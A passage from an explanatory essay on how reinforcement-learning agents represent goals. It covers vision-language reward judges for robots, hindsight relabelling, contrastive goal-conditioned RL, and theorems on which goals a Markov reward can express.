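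But the object depends on the other numbers. If the behaviour for number 2 had settled in the bottom row first, number 1 would have had to mean something else. Throughout training, the policy is rewarded for being recognisable as number 1, and what that takes changes with the discriminator. A person can have a goal like this, such as developing a style of her own without knowing yet what it will be. But she represents the aim of being distinctive, whereas the DIAYN policy receives only a number. So, as with the running robot's number 7, a DIAYN behaviour seems to have an object only once the discriminator has settled. Eysenbach and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they call these behaviours skills and define a skill as the policy for a fixed $z$, without mentioning a goal.

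### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images or video and text as input, so it can in principle score a robot's attempt at any instruction. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), researchers first trained these models to detect success and later to estimate progress as well.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such judges are. Each of 22 models watched 2,831 videos of robots and scored how well the robot carried out a given instruction, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues compared these scores with correct scores that people had checked. The average error was 0.81 points for GPT-5, 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.61 for the worst model. Lee and colleagues' own model, trained for this purpose, had the lowest error, at 0.67. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may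 do better.

Training a model to judge how well a robot carried out an instruction requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets contain mainly successes. Lee and colleagues therefore reversed hindsight relabelling by keeping the video of a success and changing the instruction to one that the robot had not carried out. They also cut videos short to create partial successes. Leaving out both kinds of example raised their smaller model's error from 0.85 to 1.45.

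They then trained a real robot arm with different judges and counted successes in 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The two models rank in the same order as they did for accuracy on the videos, where Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.91. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few trials, but the gap between 10% and 75% is too large to be due to chance.

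An average error doesn't show whether rewards are too low or too high. Rewards that are too high are more dangerous because the agent will learn to seek them out. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model labelled too many failed attempts as successes when asked for a yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 removed many of these false positives.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's progress scores with the robot's actual progress. The robots began with random movements, and the judge was their only source of reward. They reached a 50% success rate on 7 of 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini. In most of the failures, the judge gave high scores though the robot had achieved little, because the robot had learned behaviour that looked right. The judge's typical mistakes were missing a brief event,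 misreading an object that was partly out of view, and giving credit for a gripper that was only close to its target. With the researchers' own model as the judge, the robots reached 50% on 24 tasks. Failures with this model more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. When the model was trained only on videos of experts, the robots exploited it much more often.

In these cases, a designer who checked the true success rate would notice the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that this check misses. A simulated robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained with rewards from Robometer, a learned judge. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer instead,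 success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, within the margin of error.

Robometer scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures are easy to spot because the robot hardly achieves anything. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

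Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty and $p(c)$ the frequency of an outcome $c$. When the penalty is strong, loosening it changes the frequency at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if another outcome scores higher. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were thus 0.32 and 0.29 above the overall average, so both should grow at nearly the same relative rate, while attempts that made no progress should become less common.

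The effect also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. In a simulated stacking task, the robot stacked the wrong cube 69% of the time, up from 20%. Luo and colleagues had predicted this before training, from the scores of the untrained policy's attempts.

They fixed this by rescoring each attempt after putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it had been. The robot then gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer, because that drawer hasn't moved in the new images. In the stacking task, this eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator, because real objects can't be returned to their earlier positions for each video.

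When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. The shared function $R_\mathcal{G}(\cdot \mid z_g)$ barely depends on the part of $z_g$ that specifies which drawer, so the two instructions' embeddings select almost the same reward function, something like "open a drawer". By Colas and colleagues' definition, the robot is pursuing the goal it has, which isn't the one in the instruction, even if it is natural to describe this as exploiting Robometer.

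Another option is to have a model write or assemble the reward function as code, which people can inspect. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a cautious version of this approach, a vision-language model describes how a robot failed, and a program builds a reward for the recovery from a fixed set of components. If the description mentions an object that the program can't identify, the program produces no reward. This check catches incomplete descriptions but not ones that are complete and wrong. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here either. Bahrpeyma notes that its guarantee applies when a designer adds to a task reward that stays in place, and generated reward code usually replaces the task reward.

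### Does the function have to be inside the agent?

In the drawer experiments, the judge is a separate model, and the robot's policy learns only from the numbers it returns, so one might doubt that the goal is the robot's own. Suppose two robots have identical policies, but one is connected to a judge for the middle drawer and the other to a judge for the upper drawer. If the reward function is half of the goal, the robots have different goals, although nothing inside them differs. With learning switched off, they would also always behave identically. This is a reason to count a reward function as part of an agent's goal only if the agent itself contains it. Another reason comes from a proposal by Davidson and colleagues, which Abel and Ho discuss, that goals are programs that produce rewards. In people, such a program would have to run in the head.

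However, people often rely on someone else to judge whether they have achieved their goals. A novelist who wants to win a prize can't award it to herself, and she may not know how the jury will decide, but the goal is still hers. Where an artificial agent ends and its environment begins also depends partly on how we describe the system, as with Agent57 and its selection algorithm. A programmer could move $R_\mathcal{G}$ from the environment's file to the agent's without changing any reward or action.

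Whether the agent can use the reward function does make a difference. An agent that can apply the rule "$s'$ equals $z_g$" to cells it is only considering can check a plan before it acts. The novelist can do something similar, because she has some idea of what juries like. The robot's policy can't query Robometer about a drawer it hasn't opened yet. It has only the habits that past scores trained into it, which seems a better reason to doubt that the goal is the robot's own than where the scores are computed.

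When the reward function is inside the agent, its standard can move towards whatever the agent already does. In DIAYN, the discriminator learns alongside the policy, and both do better when behaviours are easy to tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues needed the entropy term to stop the agent from settling for trivially different behaviours. Robometer's weights stay fixed during training, so a robot can exploit mistakes in the reward function but can't lower the standard.

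In the simplest agents that Colas and colleagues call autotelic, engineers supply the reward function and the agent only selects which goal to pursue. More advanced ones also learn to measure their own progress. On this view, an agent can own its goals to a greater or lesser degree. The same is true of people, who choose many of their goals but learn from others what counts as achieving them.

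## Goal-conditioned policies and value functions

To pursue a goal, an agent needs a rule for choosing actions as well as a standard for success. Colas and colleagues write this rule, the *goal-conditioned policy*, as a function from states and goal embeddings to actions:

$$\Pi: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{Z}_\mathcal{G} \rightarrow \mathcal{A}$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}_\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goal embeddings. Many algorithms derive the policy from a *goal-conditioned value function* $Q(s,a,z)$. This is the counterpart of the Q-learner's $q(s,a)$ for an agent pursuing the goal with embedding $z$. The values satisfy the Bellman equation, with the goal as an extra input:

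$$Q(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_\mathcal{G}(s,a,s' \mid z) + \gamma_z(s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a',z)\right]$$

The discount $\gamma_z(s')$ is 0 if $s'$ achieves the goal and $\gamma$ otherwise. For the cell (3,2) in the grid, the equation gives these values for two actions and two goals:

| Action in (3,2) | Goal (1,2) | Goal (3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Down | 0.729 | 1 |

The same $z$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation relates the values of different states under one goal but doesn't relate values across goals. Nine goals therefore give nine separate problems. To learn about one goal while pursuing another, an agent must either reuse its experience or share parameters between the two goals.

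### From one table per goal to one network

Kaelbling's 1993 method reused experience. It estimates the number of steps to each goal, which is 0 at the goal itself and otherwise satisfies

$$DG(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} DG(s',a',g)$$

After each step, the agent can update its estimate for every goal, not just the one it was pursuing. In the grid, one move changes up to nine entries instead of one. Kaelbling reports that an agent trained this way learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data ordinary Q-learning needed. But the table has an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. The grid already has 405 entries, and the number grows with the square of the number of states.

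*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applied the same idea to a mobile robot with many sensors. The system consists of many small learners called demons, each with its own value function, reward function and stopping rule. The robot can follow only one policy at a time, so the demons learn *off-policy*, meaning they learn from actions that a different policy chose.

Some demons learn to achieve goals, but others only make predictions. For example, a demon that receives a reward of 1 for every move in a board game learns to predict how many moves are left. It doesn't choose moves to prolong the game, because its policy doesn't depend on its predictions. A function that scores outcomes therefore isn't a goal unless something also uses those scores to choose actions.

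Horde needs a separate demon for each goal, so it has no estimate for a goal that nobody has listed. Schaul and colleagues replaced the collection with one neural network, the *universal value function approximator*, which takes the state and the goal as inputs. In its factorised form, one part of the network turns the state into a vector $\phi(s)$, another turns the goal into a vector $\psi(g)$, and the value is their product:

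$$V(s,g) \approx \phi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

To train the network, Schaul and colleagues first arrange known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then find a short vector for each row and column, so that the product of a row's vector and a column's vector approximates the value in that cell. Finally, they train the two parts of the network to produce these vectors from descriptions of states and goals. In their tests, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values.

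The network computes the vector $\psi(g)$, a second representation of the goal, from the embedding it receives. Goals with similar columns get similar vectors. In the grid, (1,1) and (1,2) have neighbouring coordinates but very different columns. Along the detour from (1,1) to (1,2), the values for the goal (1,2) rise from 0.656 to 1, while those for the goal (1,1) fall from 1 to 0.656. The factorisation therefore has to give the two goals different vectors.

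Schaul and colleagues trained one network on a random half of the goals in a small gridworld, and it produced useful policies for the other half. In a maze with four rooms, a network trained only on goals in three rooms could also reach goals in the fourth. Its training had included states in the fourth room, and because goals were also states, it could apply what it had learned about those states to goals there. Good behaviour required fewer embedding dimensions than accurate values did, presumably because acting well only requires knowing which action is best.

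### Learning from the goal the agent did reach

Sharing a network doesn't help much if the agent never reaches any of its goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this problem to learning hockey. A player who misses the net to the right could conclude only that the shot failed, or also learn how to score if the net were further to the right. *Hindsight relabelling* lets an agent learn from its misses in this second way.

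Suppose all values in the grid agent's table start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. The agent starts at (1,1) with the goal of reaching (1,2), moves right twice, and stops at (3,1) because time has run out.

1. The agent stores two transitions, from (1,1) to (2,1) and from (2,1) to (3,1). For the goal (1,2), both earn 0, so the table doesn't change.
2. The training procedure looks up which goal the final state achieves, which is (3,1).
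3. It copies both transitions with (3,1) in place of (1,2) and recomputes the rewards, which are now 0 and 1.
4. It updates the second move first. This move reaches the new goal, so $Q((2,1), \text{right}, (3,1)) = 1$.
5. It then updates the first move, and $Q((1,1), \text{right}, (3,1)) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

Both values are correct, and the agent can now reach (3,1) when that is its goal. If it had updated the moves in the opposite order, the first value would have stayed at 0 until the next pass. The table still contains nothing about (1,2), but a neural network can generalise from the goals the agent has reached to ones it hasn't.

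The learning algorithm has to work off-policy, because an agent aiming for (3,1) might have moved differently. Matthews and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard version also assumes that rewards are binary and that each state achieves exactly one goal, which a known function can identify. Many goals don't meet these conditions. In a game, for example, a player may achieve several goals at once or none. Their work includes settings where the assumptions fail.

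Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested hindsight relabelling on strings of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. A standard deep Q-network solved the problem only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 strings. With relabelling, it solved problems of up to 50 bits, or about $10^{15}$ strings. The limit depends on the implementation. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), a deep Q-network failed at only 8 bits without relabelling, but learned at both 8 and 16 bits with it.

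They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Sliding required a version that relabels each transition with several states from later in the same episode. Half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper, which made the task easier to learn.

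On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five attempts. After Andrychowicz and colleagues retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

Relabelling helped even when every episode had the same goal, although training on many goals was still faster. When the reward was based on distance instead of being binary, the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, probably because the reward penalised it for pushing the box the wrong way.

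### Relabelling in random environments

Suppose a catapult at (1,1) can throw the agent over the wall. With probability 0.3 the agent lands in (1,2), and otherwise it falls into a pit, which ends the episode. For the goal (1,2), using the catapult has a value of 0.3, much less than the 0.656 for walking.

The agent tries the catapult 100 times with (1,2) as its goal, so it records 30 successes and 70 failures. For each throw, it also stores four copies in which the goal is wherever it landed. The lucky throws add 120 successes for (1,2), but the unlucky ones add only successes at reaching the pit. The estimated value of the catapult is now

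$$\frac{30 + 120}{100 + 120} = 0.68$$

so the agent prefers it to walking.

The error comes from choosing the new goal after seeing the result. Kaelbling's method of updating every goal avoids it because each throw counts towards the estimate for (1,2), whether or not the agent landed there. Relabelling with randomly chosen goals would also be unbiased, but most of those examples would have no reward, the problem hindsight relabelling was meant to solve.

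*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares the error to hindsight bias in people and constructs environments with random outcomes that produce it. It also proves that relabelling is unbiased when every action has a deterministic result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. This helps explain the good results with robot arms, whose simulators are usually deterministic.

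Researchers have proposed several corrections. *ARCHER* (2018) changes the rewards to counter the bias. *USHER* (2022) uses importance sampling, which gives less weight to examples that the procedure produces too often. In the catapult example, suitable weights would bring the estimate back down to 0.3. *USHER*'s correction led to higher success rates in a range of stochastic environments.

The proportion of relabelled examples also matters. According to *C-Learning* (2020), choosing it well could halve the agent's final distance from the goal in one maze. The paper also argues that the usual combination of Q-learning and relabelling lacks a clear objective in stochastic environments with continuous states, and proposes estimating the probability of future states directly.

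### Imitating relabelled attempts

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) drops both rewards and values. The agent relabels its past attempts with states it reached later, and then learns to imitate them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_i)\right], \qquad i \geq t$$

Here $s_i$ is the later state that serves as the goal. From the two-move walk, the agent learns to go right from (1,1) and (2,1) when its goal is (3,1). *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* repeats this process, each time using the improved policy to make new attempts.

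The weakness is that the agent copies everything it did on the way. If it had waited at (1,1) for four steps before walking to (3,1), it would learn to wait there four times out of five. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* acknowledges that relabelled attempts are optimal for reaching the goal at all, but not for reaching it quickly. Imitation also has the catapult problem, because every throw that happened to land in (1,2) becomes an example of how to get there.

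*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies another weakness. The method ignores the agent's failure to reach its original goal, so the paper adds negative feedback so that the agent also learns what its actions didn't achieve. This feedback needs care, because failure doesn't always mean the moves were bad. On the walk that ended at (3,1), both of the agent's moves were on the shortest route to (1,2), but it ran out of time before reaching it. An agent that took this failure as evidence against those moves would get worse.

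### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a *critic* to judge whether a state is likely to follow from an action. The critic receives a state, an action and a second state. In half of its examples, the second state comes from later in the same episode, and in the other half it comes from a random episode. The critic learns to tell these apart, using the same factorised form as Schaul and colleagues:

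$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$$

The policy then learns to choose the action with the highest score for its goal. No one supplies or computes a reward at any point.

Nevertheless, the critic learns a value function. To pick the later state, the procedure draws a random number $k$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ and takes the state $k$ steps ahead. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $k$ is 1 in 10% of cases, 2 in 9%, and so on. Suppose the agent walks from (1,1) to (1,2) in five moves and stays there. The later state is then (1,2) whenever $k$ is at least 5, which has probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$. This probability equals the value of (1,1) for the goal (1,2).

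Eysenbach and colleagues prove the general result. If the reward is the probability of being at the goal after the next step, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, then the best possible critic satisfies

$$e^{f(s,a,g)} = \frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g)$ is how common the goal state is in the data. Since $p(g)$ doesn't depend on the action, it doesn't affect which action is best. The critic also avoids the catapult error, because the pit makes up 70% of the outcomes it sees for the catapult.

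However, the $Q_g$ in this formula describes where the agent would end up if it kept pursuing the mixture of goals it had while collecting the data, whereas the agent needs the value of pursuing $g$ from now on. If the agent was usually heading for (3,1) when it left (1,1), the critic will underestimate its chances of reaching (1,2). Eysenbach and colleagues' proof that the policy improves requires discarding attempts on which the agent would have acted very differently with the relabelled goal. In practice, this sometimes made performance worse, so they left it out of their main experiments.

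The method still did well. It was the only one that succeeded at the hardest task with a simulated arm, moving an object from one bin to another. When the arm had to do this from camera images, its success rate stayed below 50%, but the other methods made no progress. After learning from a fixed set of recordings, a simulated four-legged robot using the method reached its goal in 54.1% of attempts in one large maze, compared with 36.9% for imitation and 47.5% for a leading method that uses rewards.

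### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement-learning agents use networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. They built the networks from blocks of four layers and added each block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. They also normalised the activity in each layer and used a smooth activation function. The critic scored actions by the distance between $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(g)$ instead of by their product.

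Wang and colleagues measured how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal. These scores aren't success rates, because an agent that reaches the goal late gets a low score even though it succeeds.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: push an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm: pick an object from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot: large maze | 61 | 441 |
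| Humanoid: open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid: U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

In eight of ten tasks, the deeper agents beat every other method that Wang and colleagues tried. In the other two, both humanoid mazes, a standard method that learns from rewards did about as well or better. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of improving gradually. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. With 256, it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze.

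Depth helped in part because it let the critic represent walls. In one maze, the robot first had to move away from the goal, as the grid agent does on its way to (1,2). The four-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even behind a wall, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the actual route. The deeper agents also combined short trips into longer ones. After training only on goals at most 3 units from the start, the 64-layer agent sometimes reached a goal at the end of a 6-unit route.

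Better data also mattered. When a deep and a shallow network learned from the same data, the deep one did better if a deep agent had collected it, but both did badly if a shallow agent had. Depth brought little benefit when agents learned from fixed recordings, and none for the reward-based methods that Wang and colleagues tested. Deeper networks also took longer to train, from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the U-shaped maze.

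### Is the reward function dispensable?

A contrastive agent receives a goal embedding and acts on it, so most people would say it has a goal. But it never receives or computes a reward. So either Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal as the pair $(z_g, R_g)$ is too narrow, or the agent has a goal-achievement function in a less obvious form.

The case for "too narrow" starts from what the agent contains. Eysenbach and colleagues say they use the reward function only to analyse their method. A mathematician can describe a falling stone as minimising a quantity called action, but the stone doesn't represent that quantity. The reward function may likewise be part of the description but not of the agent. The description also isn't unique, since shaping or rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

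This argument is stronger for the imitating agent, because it has no critic. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that relabelling an attempt with its final state is the right choice for one particular reward function, which is 0 if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends and minus infinity otherwise. *How Far I'll Go* (2022) calls this function peculiar and notes that nobody could implement it in practice. It would be odd to say that the agent's goal includes such a function.

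On the other reading, the function is implicit in the critic, and in the ideal case one can calculate it. For a fixed policy, the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose an agent goes from (1,1) to (3,1) and stays there. Its critic, after multiplying by $p(g)$, gives the two moves values of 0.9 and 1, and staying a value of 1. The rewards are therefore

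$$0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0, \qquad 1 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.1, \qquad 1 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.1$$

The agent earns 0.1 for every step that ends in (3,1) and nothing for any other step, which is the reward function from Eysenbach and colleagues' proof. Kaelbling's method similarly has an implicit reward, because adding 1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal is the same as giving a reward of −1 per step.

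The critic measures progress better than a binary reward because its values rise as the agent approaches the goal, whereas the reward stays at 0 until the agent reaches it.

This reading is problematic because a critic mixes what the agent is trying to achieve with what it has learned about the world. For example, Wang and colleagues' four-layer critic favours places that are close to the goal in a straight line. A reward function calculated from its scores would probably reward the agent for being near the goal, even behind a wall. Judged by that function, the agent is successfully pursuing an unusual goal. It seems more natural to say that it is trying to reach the target and is wrong about the route, but this requires a standard of success that doesn't come from its critic.

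The training procedure contains such a standard. Relabeling an attempt requires a function $m(s)$ that maps a state to the goal it achieves. Comparing $m(s)$ with the goal embedding gives a goal-achievement function, like the arrival reward in the grid.

Hindsight relabelling, imitation and contrastive learning all use some version of $m$, even if it only returns the whole state. These methods don't need a separate reward signal, but they do need a rule for what counts as achieving a goal. This favours the second reading, although the rule is in the training procedure and not necessarily in the critic. As with the robot arm, the trained policy runs without the training procedure or the critic.

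Using $m$ in place of a reward function also limits the agent to goals that a state can match, such as a position or an image. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to arbitrary rewards. For example, an agent can't learn to walk as fast as possible just by relabelling its attempts with the speeds it reached. It would learn to walk at any of those speeds on request, but someone would still have to specify that higher speeds are better.

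## Which goals a reward function can express

Many ordinary goals can't be checked against a single state. Someone might ask the grid agent to:

- never enter (2,2),
- stay in the top row,
- enter (3,3) twice,
- visit (3,1) and then (1,3), or
- find out whether there is food in (2,3).

Colas and colleagues call goals like "jump twice" *time-extended*, because judging whether an agent has achieved them requires a sequence of states. None of the methods in their survey used such goals.

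Some of these goals are easier to turn into rewards than others. The earlier penalty of −1 for entering (2,2) is enough to express the first goal, because the highest possible return is then 0 and only walks that never enter (2,2) get it. But the agent can't complete this goal at any particular step, since it could still enter (2,2) later.

A reward of −1 for every step outside the top row works the same way, as long as the agent can avoid leaving the row. If it can't be sure of that, the plan with the highest expected reward may not be the one most likely to achieve the goal. Suppose plan A always spends one step outside the row, while plan B has an even chance of spending none or ten. Without discounting, A's expected reward is −1 and B's is −5, although only B can achieve the goal. Ending the episode at the first step outside the row fixes this, because B's expected reward is then −0.5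 while A's is still −1.

If the goal is to find out about the food, the state has to include what the agent knows, because the cells and their contents may be the same before and after the agent looks. Colas and colleagues call goals like this *learning goals*. Their example is learning about knitting in order to knit a friend a pullover.

### One bit of memory

Suppose the agent starts at (3,2) and has to visit (3,1) and then (1,3). The shortest way is to go down to (3,1), back up to (3,2) and on to (1,3), which takes five moves. The agent has to go down the first time it is in (3,2), but up or left the second time.

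No reward that depends only on the current cell can state this goal:

1. Under such a reward, the same future rewards are available on both visits to (3,2). Some optimal policy therefore takes the same action there every time.
2. If that action is down, the agent never gets to (1,3), because (3,2) is the only way out of the bottom row.
3. If it is any other action, the agent never gets to (3,1), because (3,2) is also the only way in.
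4. So for every such reward, some policy that fails does at least as well as every policy that succeeds.

Two natural reward functions fail to express the goal. If only (1,3) gives a reward, the agent walks straight there. If (1,3) and (3,1) each give a reward of 1, the agent can enter (3,1) and stay there, for a return of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9.

One bit of memory, $m$, solves the problem. It starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent enters (3,1). The state is now the pair (cell, $m$), so there are 18 states. The reward is 1 for arriving in (1,3) with $m = 1$. The cell (3,2) has value 0.656 when $m = 0$ and 0.81 when $m = 1$, and the best action there depends on $m$.

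An agent that starts at (1,1) doesn't need the bit, because the walls force every route to (1,3) through (3,1). The ordinary reward for arriving at (1,3) is enough. So whether a reward function can express a goal depends on the environment as well as the goal.

The same trick works for other goals that depend on history. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* extends it to agents that can't observe the whole state, and shows by counterexample that the usual construction loses its guarantee for such agents. Colas and colleagues suggest building the memory into the reward function instead, for example with a recurrent neural network.

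### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated his reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. If it is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea by separating what a designer wants an agent to do from which reward would make the agent do it. The designer might accept any policy in a given set, rank policies from better to worse, or rank trajectories from better to worse. For each of these three kinds of task, they proved that there are cases no *Markov reward* (one that depends only on the current state or transition) can express.

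A small example shows why. A robot travels back and forth between two junctions, A and B. At each junction it turns left or right, and both ways lead to the other junction. The designer wants it to turn opposite ways at the two junctions and doesn't mind which is which. If the robot starts at A, a policy that turns $x$ at A and $y$ at B has the value

$$V(x,y) = \frac{r_A(x) + \gamma\, r_B(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

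Each of the four rewards appears once on both sides of this equation:

$$V(L,R) + V(R,L) = V(L,L) + V(R,R)$$

The two acceptable policies therefore have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be better than both of the others.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that the policies in a set are exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if the set can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test, because a list that allows every direction in each state also allows going left in one state and up in another. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also fails, because any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

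A reward function can express more tasks if it only has to rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Suppose the designer accepts any policy that turns left at one or both of two junctions. No reward function makes exactly those three policies optimal, but a reward of 1 for every left turn ranks all three above the policy that always turns right.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly every condition they tried, some sets were inexpressible. The more the acceptable policies differed, the fewer sets were expressible. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which of these environments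 the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a reward that expresses the task.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the two junctions, one component could count left turns and another right turns, with a minimum required for each.

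### Preferences that a Markov reward can match

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over what happens instead of a set of policies. A *history* is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal ranks probability distributions over histories ("prospects" for short). The goal doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which prospects each policy can bring about.

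Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the goal ranks one higher or treats them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
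- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A goal meets these conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks prospects as the goal does. The change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, can then serve as the reward for transition $t$ after history $h$. But this reward can depend on the entire history, so computing it may take unlimited memory.

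A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and A follows. Putting the same experience in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ alone, the condition becomes

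$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

which is the familiar sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount function can match a goal's preferences if and only if the goal meets all five conditions. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The goal of visiting (3,1) and then (1,3) violates the fifth condition. Let $t$ be arriving in (3,1), let A be walking on to (1,3), and let B be waiting. Without $t$, neither A nor B achieves the goal, so both have utility 0. With $t$ first, A has utility 1 and B still has 0, so the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 0. The two-junction task also violates the condition, because turning left at junction A reverses which turn is better at junction B. In both cases, adding memory to the state removes the problem.

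Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which the designer wants the agent to take a particular action in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this out by assuming that two policies that produce the same histories are equally good. That assumption is substantial, because an employer may care how a guard would respond to a fire even if there never is one.

Even with memory, a reward function can't express every goal. Suppose a robot should walk as fast as possible while its expected power use stays within 100 watts. Walking slowly gives 1 metre per second at 80 watts, and walking fast gives 2 metres per second at 120 watts. Slow is better because fast exceeds the limit. Now suppose each option is mixed half and half with slow. Slow stays at 1 metre per second, but the mix of fast and slow averages 1.5 metres per second at exactly 100 watts, so it is better.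 This reversal violates independence. A goal violates continuity if no gain in speed could justify even the smallest chance of a crash.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss goals that penalise risk. In one example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the goal subtracts more than 2 from the average for each unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, but the agent has to remember the first number to do so. They trace this problem to the fifth condition and resolve it by adding the first number to the state.

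People often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This explains violations by people who reason badly about a goal that meets the conditions, but not cases where the goal itself violates them. For example, someone who values both justice and mercy may have no ranking between some outcomes, which violates completeness.

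### What the theorems mean for the pair

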